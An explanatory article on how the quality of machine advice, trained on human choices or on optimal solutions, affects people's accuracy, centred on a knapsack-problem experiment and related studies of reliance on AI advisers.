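# How machine advice learned from human choices or optimal solutions affects people's accuracy on hard problems

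## What the advice is learned from and how its quality is measured

Machine advice is a recommendation that a computer model gives to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a model may propose a diagnosis to a doctor, rank applicants for a recruiter, or assess a post for a content moderator. The person can accept, change or ignore the recommendation, so their accuracy depends on both the quality of the advice and how they use it.

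Researchers study how machine advice affects accuracy by giving people hard problems along with recommendations of varying quality. In one such experiment, reported in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) had 1,408 participants solve a packing puzzle called the knapsack problem, some with help from one of six models.

### Human choices and optimal solutions

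The model learns from examples that each pair a problem with an answer, called the label. Training adjusts the model until its outputs resemble the labels. An imitation-trained adviser learns to reproduce the choices people made, whether or not they were right, while an optimally trained adviser learns from correct or best possible solutions.

Organisations often have only human choices to train a model on. Sühr and colleagues describe a healthcare company that wants a model to predict diagnoses. Its records contain the doctors' diagnoses, and finding out what a patient really had can take several specialists, so the company trains the model on every recorded diagnosis, including the wrong ones. It then typically tests the model against those same diagnoses, so repeating the doctors' errors raises the model's score.

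Some radiology tools learn to predict radiologists' diagnoses, as De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) note in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They add that an organisation's records often hold only one expert's decision per case, so there is no second opinion to compare it with. Models can also learn from later outcomes, which are neither human choices nor optimal solutions, but some outcomes are missing. For example, a test result exists only for patients whose doctor ordered the test, which is known as the selective labels problem. An outcome can also measure the wrong thing. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a model that predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. In the US, Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so such a model could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

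In some fields there is no optimal solution to compare advice with. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent eleven months in the radiology department of a large US hospital while its managers evaluated five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the department tried them. One tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an x-ray of the hand. There is no absolute measure of bone age. Radiologists use different reference atlases, and the same radiologist may read the same image differently on another day. In mammography, by contrast, a biopsy can often show whether a suspicious region is cancer. The study covered only one hospital and five tools, but it shows that a high score can mean little when it only measures agreement with experts.

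### The knapsack problem

To measure how far advice falls short of the truth, an experimenter needs a task that people find hard and whose right answer the experimenter nevertheless knows. The knapsack problem fits. There are *n* items, and item *i* has a weight *wᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. The knapsack holds a total weight of at most *W*. In the "0-1" version each item either goes in whole or stays out, which a variable *xᵢ* records as 1 or 0. The task is to

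maximise *v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ*

subject to *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ W*, with every *xᵢ* equal to 0 or 1.

A knapsack has a capacity of 10, and there are three items to choose from. Item A weighs 6 and has a value of 8. Items B and C each weigh 5 and have a value of 6. The best choice is B and C, which fill the knapsack exactly and give a total value of 12. A person who sensibly starts with the item that has the most value per unit of weight would take A (1.33, against 1.2 for the others). That leaves 4 units of room, too little for B or C, so the total value is only 8.

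If most people pack A, an adviser trained on their choices will recommend A, while one trained on optimal solutions will recommend B and C if it has learned those solutions well.

Three items allow only eight combinations, but every further item doubles the number, and the 18 items in the experiment by Sühr and colleagues allow 262,144. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every large knapsack problem quickly. At this size, though, a computer finds the exact answer with ease, by a method called dynamic programming. It builds a table of the best value *V(i, c)* obtainable from the first *i* items with capacity *c*, using the rule

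*V(i, c)* = the larger of *V(i−1, c)* and *vᵢ + V(i−1, c−wᵢ)*.

The first term leaves item *i* out, and the second includes it if it fits. In the small example, the last step decides whether to include item C at capacity 10. Without C, the best value from A and B is 8. Including C gives 6 plus the best value from A and B in the remaining 5 units, which is also 6, so the final entry in the table is 12. For 18 items and a capacity of 250, the largest in the experiment, the table needs about 4,500 entries.

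This is why the puzzle can stand in for problems whose true answer nobody can check. The participants do not know the best packing, as the doctors do not know the true disease, but the experimenter knows the best packing and can grade every answer and piece of advice against it.

### Two measures of quality

Advice quality is how good a recommendation is compared with the true best answer. Sühr and colleagues measure it in two ways. Economic performance is the value of a packing divided by the value of the best packing. In the small case, packing A alone gives an economic performance of 8/12, or 67%. The optimality rate is the share of solutions that reach the best possible value. An adviser that always recommends A in the small case has an optimality rate of 0.

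Economic performance and optimality rate can rank advisers in opposite orders. Suppose one adviser finds the best packing on half of all problems and gets 60% of the best value on the rest. Its economic performance is 80% and its optimality rate is 50%. A second adviser that always gets 95% of the best value but never finds the best packing has a higher economic performance, 95%, and an optimality rate of 0%. Which measure matters depends on how bad a near miss is. Someone loading a van can accept 95% of the best load, but a nearly correct diagnosis may still name the wrong disease.

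People's answers can be close to the best value on average even when few of them are optimal. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems each, with two attempts at every problem. The participants found the best packing in 37.4% of attempts, but their answers averaged 97.4% of the best value. Problems on which fewer people found the optimum tended to have a higher average value (a correlation of 0.84 between difficulty and value, though across only eight problems). Problems with many nearly perfect packings would produce that pattern, because people could easily get close to the best value without finding the best packing.

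A drug trial offers a weaker example. In *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023), 40 people took three stimulants and a placebo in separate sessions. The drugs significantly lowered the value people attained but had no significant effect on their chance of finding the optimum. Both estimated effects were negative, so the results on the two measures differ in statistical significance but not in direction.

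Economic performance also has to be compared with a baseline, such as the value earned by adding items at random until the knapsack is full. Random packing earned 85.3% of the best value in the problems that Murawski and Bossaerts used, but only about 60% in those that Sühr and colleagues used. People reached 97% in the first study. In the second, people without advice reached about 90% and found the optimum about 20% of the time. Both groups did less well than these percentages suggest, because they closed only about four-fifths of the gap between random packing and the optimum in the first study and about three-quarters in the second.

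### What the training loss rewards

During training a model adjusts itself to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far its outputs lie from the labels. The models in Sühr and colleagues' experiment used binary cross-entropy, computed item by item. For each item the model outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, which one can read as its estimate of the chance that the item belongs in the knapsack. The label *y* is 1 if the item is in the recorded packing and 0 if it is not. The loss for that item is

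*−[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]*,

which is small when *p* is close to the label and grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong.

Suppose 70 of 100 people pack A in the small case and the other 30 pack B and C. The average loss on item A is lowest when *p* equals the share of people who packed it, so a model that has fitted these labels outputs 0.7 for A and 0.3 for each of B and C. Sühr and colleagues packed items in order of output, highest first, until they reached the weight limit. Here A goes in first and nothing else fits. If the labels come from optimal solutions instead, they are 0 for A and 1 for each of B and C, and the same procedure packs B and C.

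In this example, an adviser that imitates people always recommends what most of them chose, so it removes mistakes only when a minority makes them. The 100 people average a value of 9.2, but the adviser recommends a packing with a value of 8 because 70 of them chose it. If 70 had packed B and C instead, the people would average 10.8 and the adviser would recommend the best packing every time. The effect will be less clear-cut in a real model, which learns from many different problems at once. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts where they agree and from outcomes elsewhere. They acknowledge that this assumes agreement is a sign of being right, an assumption that fails when 70 people agree on packing A.

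The loss formula does not include the items' values. If the value of item A rises from 8 to 11, the best packing is still B and C, so the optimal labels stay the same, as does the loss for the same outputs. But the economic performance of packing A rises from 67% to 92%. A model can therefore lower its loss without improving its packings to the same degree, or at all.

Sühr and colleagues chose this loss because they wanted to build advisers for cases where a company can't compute the value of a solution. If it could, it would simply train the model to maximise that value. To get the better models to work, Sühr and colleagues made two concessions by sorting the items by value per unit of weight and rescaling weights and values.

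They also departed from the company's situation in a more important way, by training all six models on optimal solutions. Collecting human answers, training a model on them and repeating the study would have cost too much. The six models were still imperfect, averaging between 72% and 92% in economic performance, and the three weakest, at 72% to 84%, almost never found the best packing. The researchers later trained models on their participants' answers and found a wide range of quality that comfortably included the six, which supports the quality levels they chose. But this is not evidence that a model trained on human answers would make the same mistakes as an equally good model trained on optimal solutions, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to two equally good models. Their experiment therefore provides strong evidence about the quality of advice but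 little about its human-likeness.

### Why people find the problem hard

In the study by Murawski and Bossaerts, participants began by packing the items with the most value per unit of weight, much as a simple computer method called the greedy algorithm does, and then tried to improve the result by swapping items. They tried 14 different sets of items on average, although a typical problem had well over a thousand ways to fill the knapsack. They seldom took out an item they had put in early, so their first full knapsack largely determined how close they ended up to the best one.

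How much this hurts depends on the problem. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) describes a difficulty measure called Sahni-*k*, which is the number of items one must choose by trying combinations before the greedy method can complete the best packing. The small case has a Sahni-*k* of 1. The greedy method alone ends with A, but once B is in the knapsack, A no longer fits and the method picks C. About 77% of people solved problems with a Sahni-*k* of 0, and about 7% solved those with a Sahni-*k* of 4. Bowman and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as Sahni-*k* rose, with 50.3% of attempts correct overall.

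Limits on memory and arithmetic probably explain the difficulty. Replacing several items at once requires holding several in mind, and the table that dynamic programming fills in is far too large for human working memory. Ranking items by value per weight requires division, which people do poorly when values and weights rise together. Success fell as the correlation between values and weights rose, but Murawski and Bossaerts used only eight problems, too few to separate its effect from that of Sahni-*k*.

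Sahni-*k* is tied to one method of solution, whereas later work looks for difficulty in the problem itself. This work mostly uses a yes-or-no version, in which the task is to decide whether any packing can reach a given target value. In the small case, a target of 5 is obviously within reach and 19 obviously is not, while 12 and 13 take some thought. Yadav, Sardina and colleagues (2018), in *Phase transition in the knapsack problem*, showed that computers need the most time near the boundary where random problems switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. The 22 people whose moves they analysed also slowed down there. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, found that accuracy drops near the corresponding boundary in a route-planning task and a logic puzzle too, even though people spend longer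 on those problems.

People can also find the best answer without knowing that it is the best. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024) point out that checking whether a given packing reaches a target takes a few additions, whereas proving that no packing reaches it may require ruling out a vast number of packings. In Murawski and Bossaerts' study, 31.2% of the people who found the optimum on their first attempt failed to find it on their second.

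Sühr and colleagues set harder problems than most of these. Each problem had 18 items instead of the earlier study's 10 to 12, and a time limit of three minutes instead of four. The items' values also correlated almost perfectly with their weights (0.98 on average).

### Accepting, ignoring and the two ways to go wrong

Someone working on the small case has packed A, and a model recommends B and C. They accept the advice if they submit B and C, and ignore it if they submit A. With 18 items, there are many ways to follow the advice only in part, such as copying most of the recommendation and swapping the rest.

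Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is better than the answer one gives. Someone who sticks with A after being advised to pack B and C under-relies and loses 4 units of value. Over-reliance is following advice that is worse than what one would have done alone. Someone who would have found B and C but submits A because an imitation-trained adviser recommends it over-relies and also loses 4 units. Accepting poor advice is not over-reliance if the person would have done worse alone. Someone who would have packed only B gains 2 units by switching to A, even though A is still the wrong answer.

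In Sühr and colleagues' knapsack experiment, the screen displayed the value of the person's own packing and that of the recommendation, so anyone could see which was higher. Under-reliance in this task is therefore hard to attribute to ignorance of which answer was better. A doctor who disagrees with a model has no such display, and people may not judge which answer is better as well in settings like that.

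Under-reliance is easier to detect than over-reliance because the data include both the submitted answer and the advice. To detect over-reliance in a particular case, an experimenter also needs to know what the person would have answered without the advice, and so has to ask for an answer before revealing it. Sühr and colleagues displayed the recommendation while people were packing, so over-reliance can appear in their results only as a difference between people who had advice and people who had none.

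## How user accuracy changes as the advice gets better

The response curve is the accuracy of people with advice, as a function of the quality of that advice. To draw one, an experimenter gives several groups of people advisers of different quality and plots each group's accuracy against the quality of its adviser. If *q* is the quality of the advice and *R(q)* is the average accuracy of the people who receive it, then

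*R(q) = q + δ(q)*,

where *δ(q)* is the amount by which people improve on the advice, or make it worse if the number is negative. People who always copied the advice would produce a diagonal line with a slope of 1. People who always ignored it would produce a flat line at the level they reach alone.

People can be more accurate than their adviser and still do worse than they would have alone. For example, if people score 90% alone and 88% with an adviser that scores 70%, they outperform the adviser by 18 points but lose 2 points by using it.

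Sühr and colleagues call the curve the collaborative characteristic function. They let *δ* depend on the model itself as well as on its quality, because people may react differently to two equally good models. Their experiment has only one model at each level of quality, so it can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of the particular model.

### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues recruited people in the UK through Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants. Each participant completed a tutorial and two practice problems with feedback, then solved ten knapsack problems of 18 items, with three minutes for each. When the time ran out, the program submitted whatever was in the knapsack. Participants learned their scores only at the end. Of the 1,408 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded 119 for reloading the page or using the browser's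 back button, which left 1,289.

Of these people, 893 took part in the comparison of advisers. The other 396 worked without advice in a separate test of bonus payments. The 893 were randomly assigned to work alone or to see recommendations from one of six models, labelled q1 to q6. They could all earn £2 for averaging at least 70% of the best value, plus £0.10 for every percentage point above that.

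| Adviser | Average economic performance of the advice | Standard deviation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 117 |
| q1 | 71.7% | 8.3 | 64 |
| q2 | 80.0% | 10.5 | 78 |
| q3 | 84.4% | 9.8 | 194 |
| q4 | 88.4% | 10.5 | 179 |
| q5 | 89.9% | 8.8 | 70 |
| q6 | 92.0% | 8.5 | 191 |

The standard deviations show how much each model's advice varied from problem to problem. From q2 upwards, they are at least twice as large as the gaps between neighbouring models' averages. The averages of q4 and q5 differ by only 1.5 points, so someone who saw ten recommendations could hardly have told the two models apart.

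Sühr and colleagues trained the six models on optimal solutions, as stand-ins for models trained on human choices. This saved money and let them run all six groups at once. In their theory, each model learns from the answers people gave with the previous model's advice, so following it would have meant running the groups one after another. They used trained models rather than deliberately worsened exact solutions because they wanted the spread of good and bad recommendations that a trained model produces.

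The models later trained on participants' answers covered the whole range from 72% to 92%, so these quality levels are realistic for advisers trained to imitate people, though the specific mistakes may not be.

### Twenty points of advice quality for three points of accuracy

People without advice reached an economic performance of 90.9%. Those advised by the worst model (q1) reached 89.4%, and those advised by the best (q6) reached 92.6%. From q1 to q6, advice quality rose by 20.3 points and user accuracy by 3.2, an average gain of about 0.16 points in accuracy for each extra point of advice quality.

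As the advice got better, people improved on it less. People given q1 advice were about 17.5 points more accurate than the advice itself. With the better q6 advice, the difference was half a point, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.46). At that quality, people are about as accurate as the advice, which matters when a company retrains its model on assisted decisions.

For the models in between, Sühr and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each group differed from the group without advice, after adjusting for the time people spent on each problem. The numbers below are percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, and researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero.

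| Adviser | Difference in economic performance | Difference in optimality rate |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | −1.3 (0.4) | −4.1 (2.6) |
| q2 | +0.1 (0.4) | −1.6 (2.8) |
| q3 | +0.5 (0.5) | −3.2 (2.0) |
| q4 | +1.5 (0.3) | +3.3 (2.1) |
| q5 | +2.5 (0.4) | +5.2 (2.6) |
| q6 | +2.1 (0.3) | +8.8 (2.1) |

On average, q4 and q5 packed slightly worse than people did alone, but people with these advisers did better than people without. This can happen because an adviser that is worse on average can still be better on particular problems. Suppose a person would get 100% on one problem and 80% on another, while the adviser gets 80% and 95%. The person averages 90% and the adviser 87.5%, but someone who picks the better packing each time averages 97.5%. Participants were far from always choosing the better packing, and some submitted packings worth less than the recommendation on their screen.

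The experiment did not test advice above 92%. If the trend continued at the same slope, perfect advice would bring people to only about 94%. But the slope may well change above 92%, because people who repeatedly saw the recommendations beat their own packing might start to copy them.

People without advice found the best packing on about 20% of problems. Users of the three weakest models did so almost as often, even though those models almost never found it, so nearly all the optimal packings in these groups must have been the users' own work. With q6, the optimality rate was about 9 percentage points higher than without advice, an increase of nearly half, whereas the average value rose by only about 2%.

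People advised by q6 also found the optimum significantly more often than q6 itself did, although their average value was about the same. So when they missed the optimum, their packings fell further below it on average than q6's did when it missed. Some people improved q6's near-optimal packings to optimal ones, while others submitted packings worth much less than the advice.

### Whether bad advice does harm

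The group with the worst adviser (q1) scored 1.5 points lower than the group with no adviser. The raw difference is not significant (p = 0.147), so a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if the advice had no effect. With only 64 people in the q1 group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3.5 points to a gain of about half a point. Two groups without advice, which differed only in whether they took a quiz about their pay, were 0.9 points apart.

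The regression estimate of the loss, by contrast, is 1.3 points and is significant (p < 0.01). But the regression adjusts for time spent, which the advice may itself affect. If people slow down to check bad advice and the extra time leads to better packings, that time makes up for part of the harm, and adjusting for it overstates the loss. If bad advice leads people to stop early instead, the lost time is part of the harm, and the adjusted estimate leaves it out.

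The adjustment can also bias the comparison between groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but people in different groups who took the same time need not be alike. Someone who finished in 90 seconds despite distracting advice may be a faster solver than someone who finished in 90 seconds without any.

Here the adjustment barely changed the estimate, from 1.5 points to 1.3. The result became significant because the standard error fell from about 1.0, as implied by the raw p-value, to 0.44. That fall is surprisingly large, since the same adjustment lowered the standard error only from about 0.8 to 0.7 in the comparison of the two groups without advice. The standard error could be this low if the calculation treated each person's ten answers as coming from ten different people, although the note under the table describes standard errors that allow for the repetition. With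 a standard error near 0.9, the loss of 1.3 points would not be significant. The gain from q6 would still be significant if its standard error doubled.

The optimality rates are also inconclusive. The estimates for the three weakest models are all negative, but none is significant, and all three comparisons use the same 117 people who received no advice. If those people happened to do unusually well, all three estimates would be too low.

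The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that bad advice harms people on this task, and fairly good evidence that any harm is small. Participants who always copied q1's recommendations would have done 19 points worse on average than people working alone, but the actual loss was at most a few points.

### Why the curve is flatter than the diagonal

For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) provides a formula that helps explain both the low slope and the small harm. Let *h* be the share of cases people get right alone and *q* the share the adviser gets right. Let *a* be the share of correct advice that people take when their own answer was wrong, and *b* the share of wrong advice that they take when their own answer was right. If the adviser's errors are unrelated to the people's, accuracy with advice is

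*R(q) = hq + h(1 − q)(1 − b) + (1 − h)qa*.

The first term covers cases where both are right. In the second, the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and in the third the person is wrong and accepts correct advice. Collecting the terms that contain *q* gives

*R(q) = h(1 − b) + [hb + (1 − h)a] q*.

The slope, in square brackets, is a weighted average of the two acceptance rates, so it reaches 1 only if people accept all the advice.

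Suppose people are right 60% of the time on their own, accept correct advice half the time when they are wrong, and accept wrong advice a fifth of the time when they are right. Their accuracy then rises with the adviser's at a slope of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. An adviser that is right 90% of the time brings them to about 77%. One that is right 37.5% of the time leaves them at 60%, and only a less accurate adviser lowers their accuracy. If they accepted correct and wrong advice equally often, any adviser less accurate than they are would lower it.

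The formula does not apply directly to the knapsack experiment, because a packing can be partly good, but the logic is similar. The adjusted estimates put the break-even point near q2, whose advice averaged 80%, about 11 points below what people reached alone. If people had taken advice regardless of its quality, they would have needed an adviser as good as themselves to break even.

The formula gives a straight line only if the acceptance rates are the same for every adviser. If people follow better advisers more often, the line curves, because accepting more advice raises accuracy when most of it is right. Several experiments have examined whether people follow better advisers more often.

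### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

An early set of large experiments separated the accuracy people hear about from the accuracy they see. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had 1,994 people predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. The participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some heard that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others heard nothing. The predictions on the screen were identical in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from the stated number. (The researchers had built four real models with these accuracies that agreed on all forty cases, so the statement was true.)

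When people's first prediction differed from the model's, they switched to the model's more often if they had been told it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had been told 60%, 70% or nothing. Halfway through, they saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. After that, the originally stated accuracy explained 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from 6.1%.

In a second experiment, 757 people saw the model get either 55% or 100% of its predictions right. Among those who saw 55%, the accuracy they had originally been told, 60% or 90%, made no detectable difference. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model's accuracy in the first half and then showed everyone the same predictions in the second. People followed the model more if it had been more accurate in the first half, whatever accuracy they had been told at the start. The stated accuracy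 still had some effect on people who had seen the model get 55% right, perhaps because the two stated values, 50% and 90%, were further apart than in the second experiment.

Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, so their results do not show how user accuracy changes as the advice gets better. Following the model more often would probably have helped almost everyone, since only 68 of the 1,994 people in the first experiment matched or beat it in the first half. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) also found that trust rose with accuracy, across classifiers that were right 3%, 76% and 97% of the time. Accuracy affected trust more than how faithfully the explanations reflected the classifier's reasoning.

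People don't always use advice well when they know how accurate it is. In loan-prediction experiments by He and Buijsman, explaining a system's stated accuracy with analogies did not lead people to rely on the system appropriately. The researchers suspect that people relied on it too little because they overestimated their own ability.

People can also learn an adviser's quality from feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who were told the right answers adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few conversations. The experiment found no "truth advantage", which suggests that being correct did not make advice more persuasive. People would then depend on feedback to judge an adviser, and doctors who rarely learn the true diagnosis get little of it. The knapsack participants got no scores between problems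 either, but they could compare the value of the advice with that of their own packing.

### A task where bad advice did harm

Without a display of that kind, poor advice can measurably reduce people's accuracy. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave 545 people transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw guesses from GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and could change their own. The researchers selected transcripts that GPT-4 had judged correctly or wrongly so that its advice was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Half of the participants learned how accurate their advice was.

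| Adviser's accuracy | Change in user accuracy, adviser's accuracy hidden | Change in user accuracy, adviser's accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

Only the loss of 5 points and the two gains of 10 are significant. When the adviser's accuracy was hidden, people switched to its guess in 22% to 25% of cases at all three accuracy levels. They expected it to be right about 60% of the time, but only the best adviser was that accurate. When people were told the adviser's accuracy, they switched less often, in 14% of cases for the worst adviser and 17% for the middle one.

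Final accuracy rose from 26% to 48% across the three hidden advisers, but part of that rise comes from easier transcripts. Each level of advice quality used different transcripts, and people's own first guesses were right only 28% of the time on the set with the worst adviser, against 41% and 37% on the other two. The change from each person's first guesses to their final answers is a fairer measure. It rose by about 15 points while advice quality rose by 40, a slope of a little under 0.4. With disclosure, the slope was about 0.24 because the worst adviser no longer lowered people's accuracy. The flatter slope was the better result here, so a steep slope does not by itself show that people use advice well.

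### Equally accurate advisers with different effects

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a small experiment with 110 people, supports the warning by Sühr and colleagues that people may react differently to equally good models. Four of its five AI advisers were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, which the paper calls metacognitive sensitivity. People who started at 53% to 57% accuracy reached 67%, 69%, 73% and 78% with these four advisers, in order from the least to the most informative confidence.

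The fifth adviser was right only 55% of the time, but its users also reached 78%. Each adviser had only 21 to 23 users, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the 11-point gap between users of equally accurate advisers is more than three times the whole rise in the knapsack experiment. A response curve drawn from one model per accuracy level could look quite different with another set of models, even on the same task.

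### Language models as advisers

A chatbot's recommendation varies between users because it depends on what they ask. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested how this affects the difference between a strong and a weak model. They had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, taken from a standard test of language models, with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

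GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than the other model when both received the full questions directly. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points if they could consult the chatbot immediately and 5 points if they first had to answer alone. Between these two models, each additional point of model accuracy therefore raised user accuracy by an average of about 0.36 points in the first case and 0.2 in the second. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o by itself.

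Chang and colleagues offer two reasons for the smaller gap. People's questions were more ambiguous than the full test questions, which lowered the strong model's accuracy, and people sometimes noticed mistakes in the chatbot's reasoning, which the weak model made more often. Across individual questions, the chatbot's accuracy on its own had a correlation of only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it, whereas two measurements of the same underlying accuracy would have correlated at 0.88 or more.

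Two experiments, each with 13 language models, covered a wider range of quality, using training computation as a rough measure of it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) studied 300 professional translators. A tenfold increase in a model's training computation raised the grades of their work by 0.18 standard deviations, with larger gains for less skilled translators.

A second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), found no such improvement in quality among more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Experts graded the work out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people using a model averaged 4.34. The models' own answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in computation, and the best model averaged more than 6. Yet people's grades stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used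 (p = 0.85 for the trend). People using the weakest models scored higher than those models did alone (3.3 to 3.7), but people using the strongest models scored well below what those models achieved alone.

Participants' final work was worse than what the best models could produce. Merali concludes that people actively degraded the models' work, but participants wrote their own requests, so they may never have received answers as good as the ones Merali collected from the models for comparison. ChatBench points to the same problem. The pay scheme may also have mattered, because a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a 7. With 13 models and a control group, there were fewer than 40 people per group on average, so a modest upward slope could have gone unnoticed.

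## When people accept, ignore or over-rely on advice

Two groups can reach the same accuracy even if one follows nearly all the advice it gets, good and bad, and the other ignores nearly all of it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare, in each case, the answer a person would give alone, the advice, and the person's final answer.

### Four outcomes when advice is right or wrong

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. If a person's first answer matches the advice, their final answer reveals little about reliance, because they may have relied on the advice or kept to their own judgement (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*). The remaining cases, where either the first answer or the advice is right and the other is wrong, have four possible outcomes.

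The table applies them to the people in the previous section's example, who are right 60% of the time on their own. They accept correct advice half the time when they are wrong, and wrong advice a fifth of the time when they are right. Their adviser is right 75% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to theirs.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
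| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | 15 |
| Right | Right | Right | Reliance unknown | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Reliance unknown | 10 |

With advice, these people are right in 72 cases, which is 12 more than when they decide alone but 3 fewer than if they had copied the adviser every time.

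Researchers summarise the four outcomes with two rates:

*relative AI reliance = correct reliance ÷ (correct reliance + incorrect self-reliance)*

*relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)*

Here the rates are 15/30, or 50%, and 12/15, or 80%. Someone who always recognised the right answer would score 100% on both.

Many experimenters instead call it over-reliance whenever someone ends up with the adviser's wrong answer, even if that was already the person's own answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found ten that counted this way and ten that used the four outcomes. The choice of method can reverse the conclusion about whether people trust the adviser too much or too little. In the example, the adviser is wrong in 25 cases and people end up wrong in 13 of them, so the broader count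 gives an over-reliance rate of 52%. Its under-reliance rate is 20%, because people miss correct advice in 15 of the other 75 cases. By the four outcomes, the same people over-rely in 20% of the cases where they could and under-rely in 50% of the cases where they could.

### What changes when answers have grades

A knapsack packing can be worth 70%, 88% or 100% of the best value, so solutions are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. Someone can under-rely on advice that is far from optimal. People can also combine the advice with their own ideas and reach a solution that is better than both or worse than both. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out a similar difficulty with language models, whose answers can be partly correct.

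The size of a mistake also matters. Rejecting a recommendation worth one percentage point more than one's own packing is a smaller mistake than rejecting one worth twenty points more, although both count as under-reliance.

Over-reliance can't be identified from the knapsack data, because Sühr and colleagues didn't record participants' own answers before showing them the advice. A participant who submits a recommended packing worth 88% may have lost 7 points by giving up one worth 95%, or gained 8 by replacing one worth 80%. Comparing groups gives only the net effect, in which one person's gain can offset another's loss.

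Asking people to answer before they see the advice would solve this problem, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so at least once. But it may change how people use the advice. In *ChatBench*, having a strong rather than a weak chatbot made less difference for people who had to answer alone first. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, or they may judge the advice better because they have already thought about the question. An experiment that asks for an answer first therefore measures reliance in a somewhat different situation from one that shows the recommendation from the start.

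### The best-of-two benchmark

The best-of-two benchmark is the score people would get if they always submitted the better of their own answer and the advice. In the table's example it is 90%, because at least one of the two answers is right in all but 10 cases. People score 18 points below it, losing 15 points through under-reliance on the advice and 3 through over-reliance.

Sühr and colleagues had no unaided answers, so they used the packing each person submitted. If *f* is the value of that packing and *m* the value of the recommendation, both as shares of the best value, then

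*benchmark = average of max(f, m)*

and the gap between the benchmark and people's actual performance is

*gap = (share of packings worth less than the advice) × (average shortfall of those packings)*.

This version leaves out over-reliance. Someone who could have reached 95% accuracy but copied advice that was 88% accurate has *f* = *m*, so they add nothing to the gap. This version gives a benchmark of 87% for the table instead of 90%, because it treats the three over-reliance cases as if nobody had known the right answer.

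Participants fell short of even this more lenient standard, although the screen displayed both values, and the gap grew as the models improved. Sühr and colleagues identify two opposing trends. People followed better models more often, which by itself would narrow the gap. But when they did not follow a better model, they were much more likely to do worse than it, and this outweighed the first trend.

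Suppose users of a weak adviser copy 10% of its recommendations, and a tenth of their other packings are worth less than the advice. Then 9% of all their packings fall short. If users of a strong adviser copy 40% but half of their other packings fall short, the total is 30%. The strong adviser's users follow advice four times as often, but they also choose a packing worse than the recommended one more often.

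The gap can therefore grow even if people judge good advice no worse than bad, because they lose more by ignoring better advice. For example, someone who always submits a packing worth 90% loses nothing by ignoring a recommendation worth 72%, but loses 5 percentage points by ignoring one worth 95%.

With the best model, q6, people gained only slightly more by improving on the advice than they lost by falling short of it. Sühr and colleagues propose a simple fix, in which the program replaces any packing worse than the recommendation with the recommendation itself. This would have kept the gains and removed the losses, but it only works where a computer can calculate the value of an answer, so a hospital couldn't use it to choose automatically between two diagnoses.

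### Why people submitted the worse packing

Participants may have been inattentive, wanted to submit their own work, distrusted the model, or never compared the two numbers. The experiment can't separate these explanations well.

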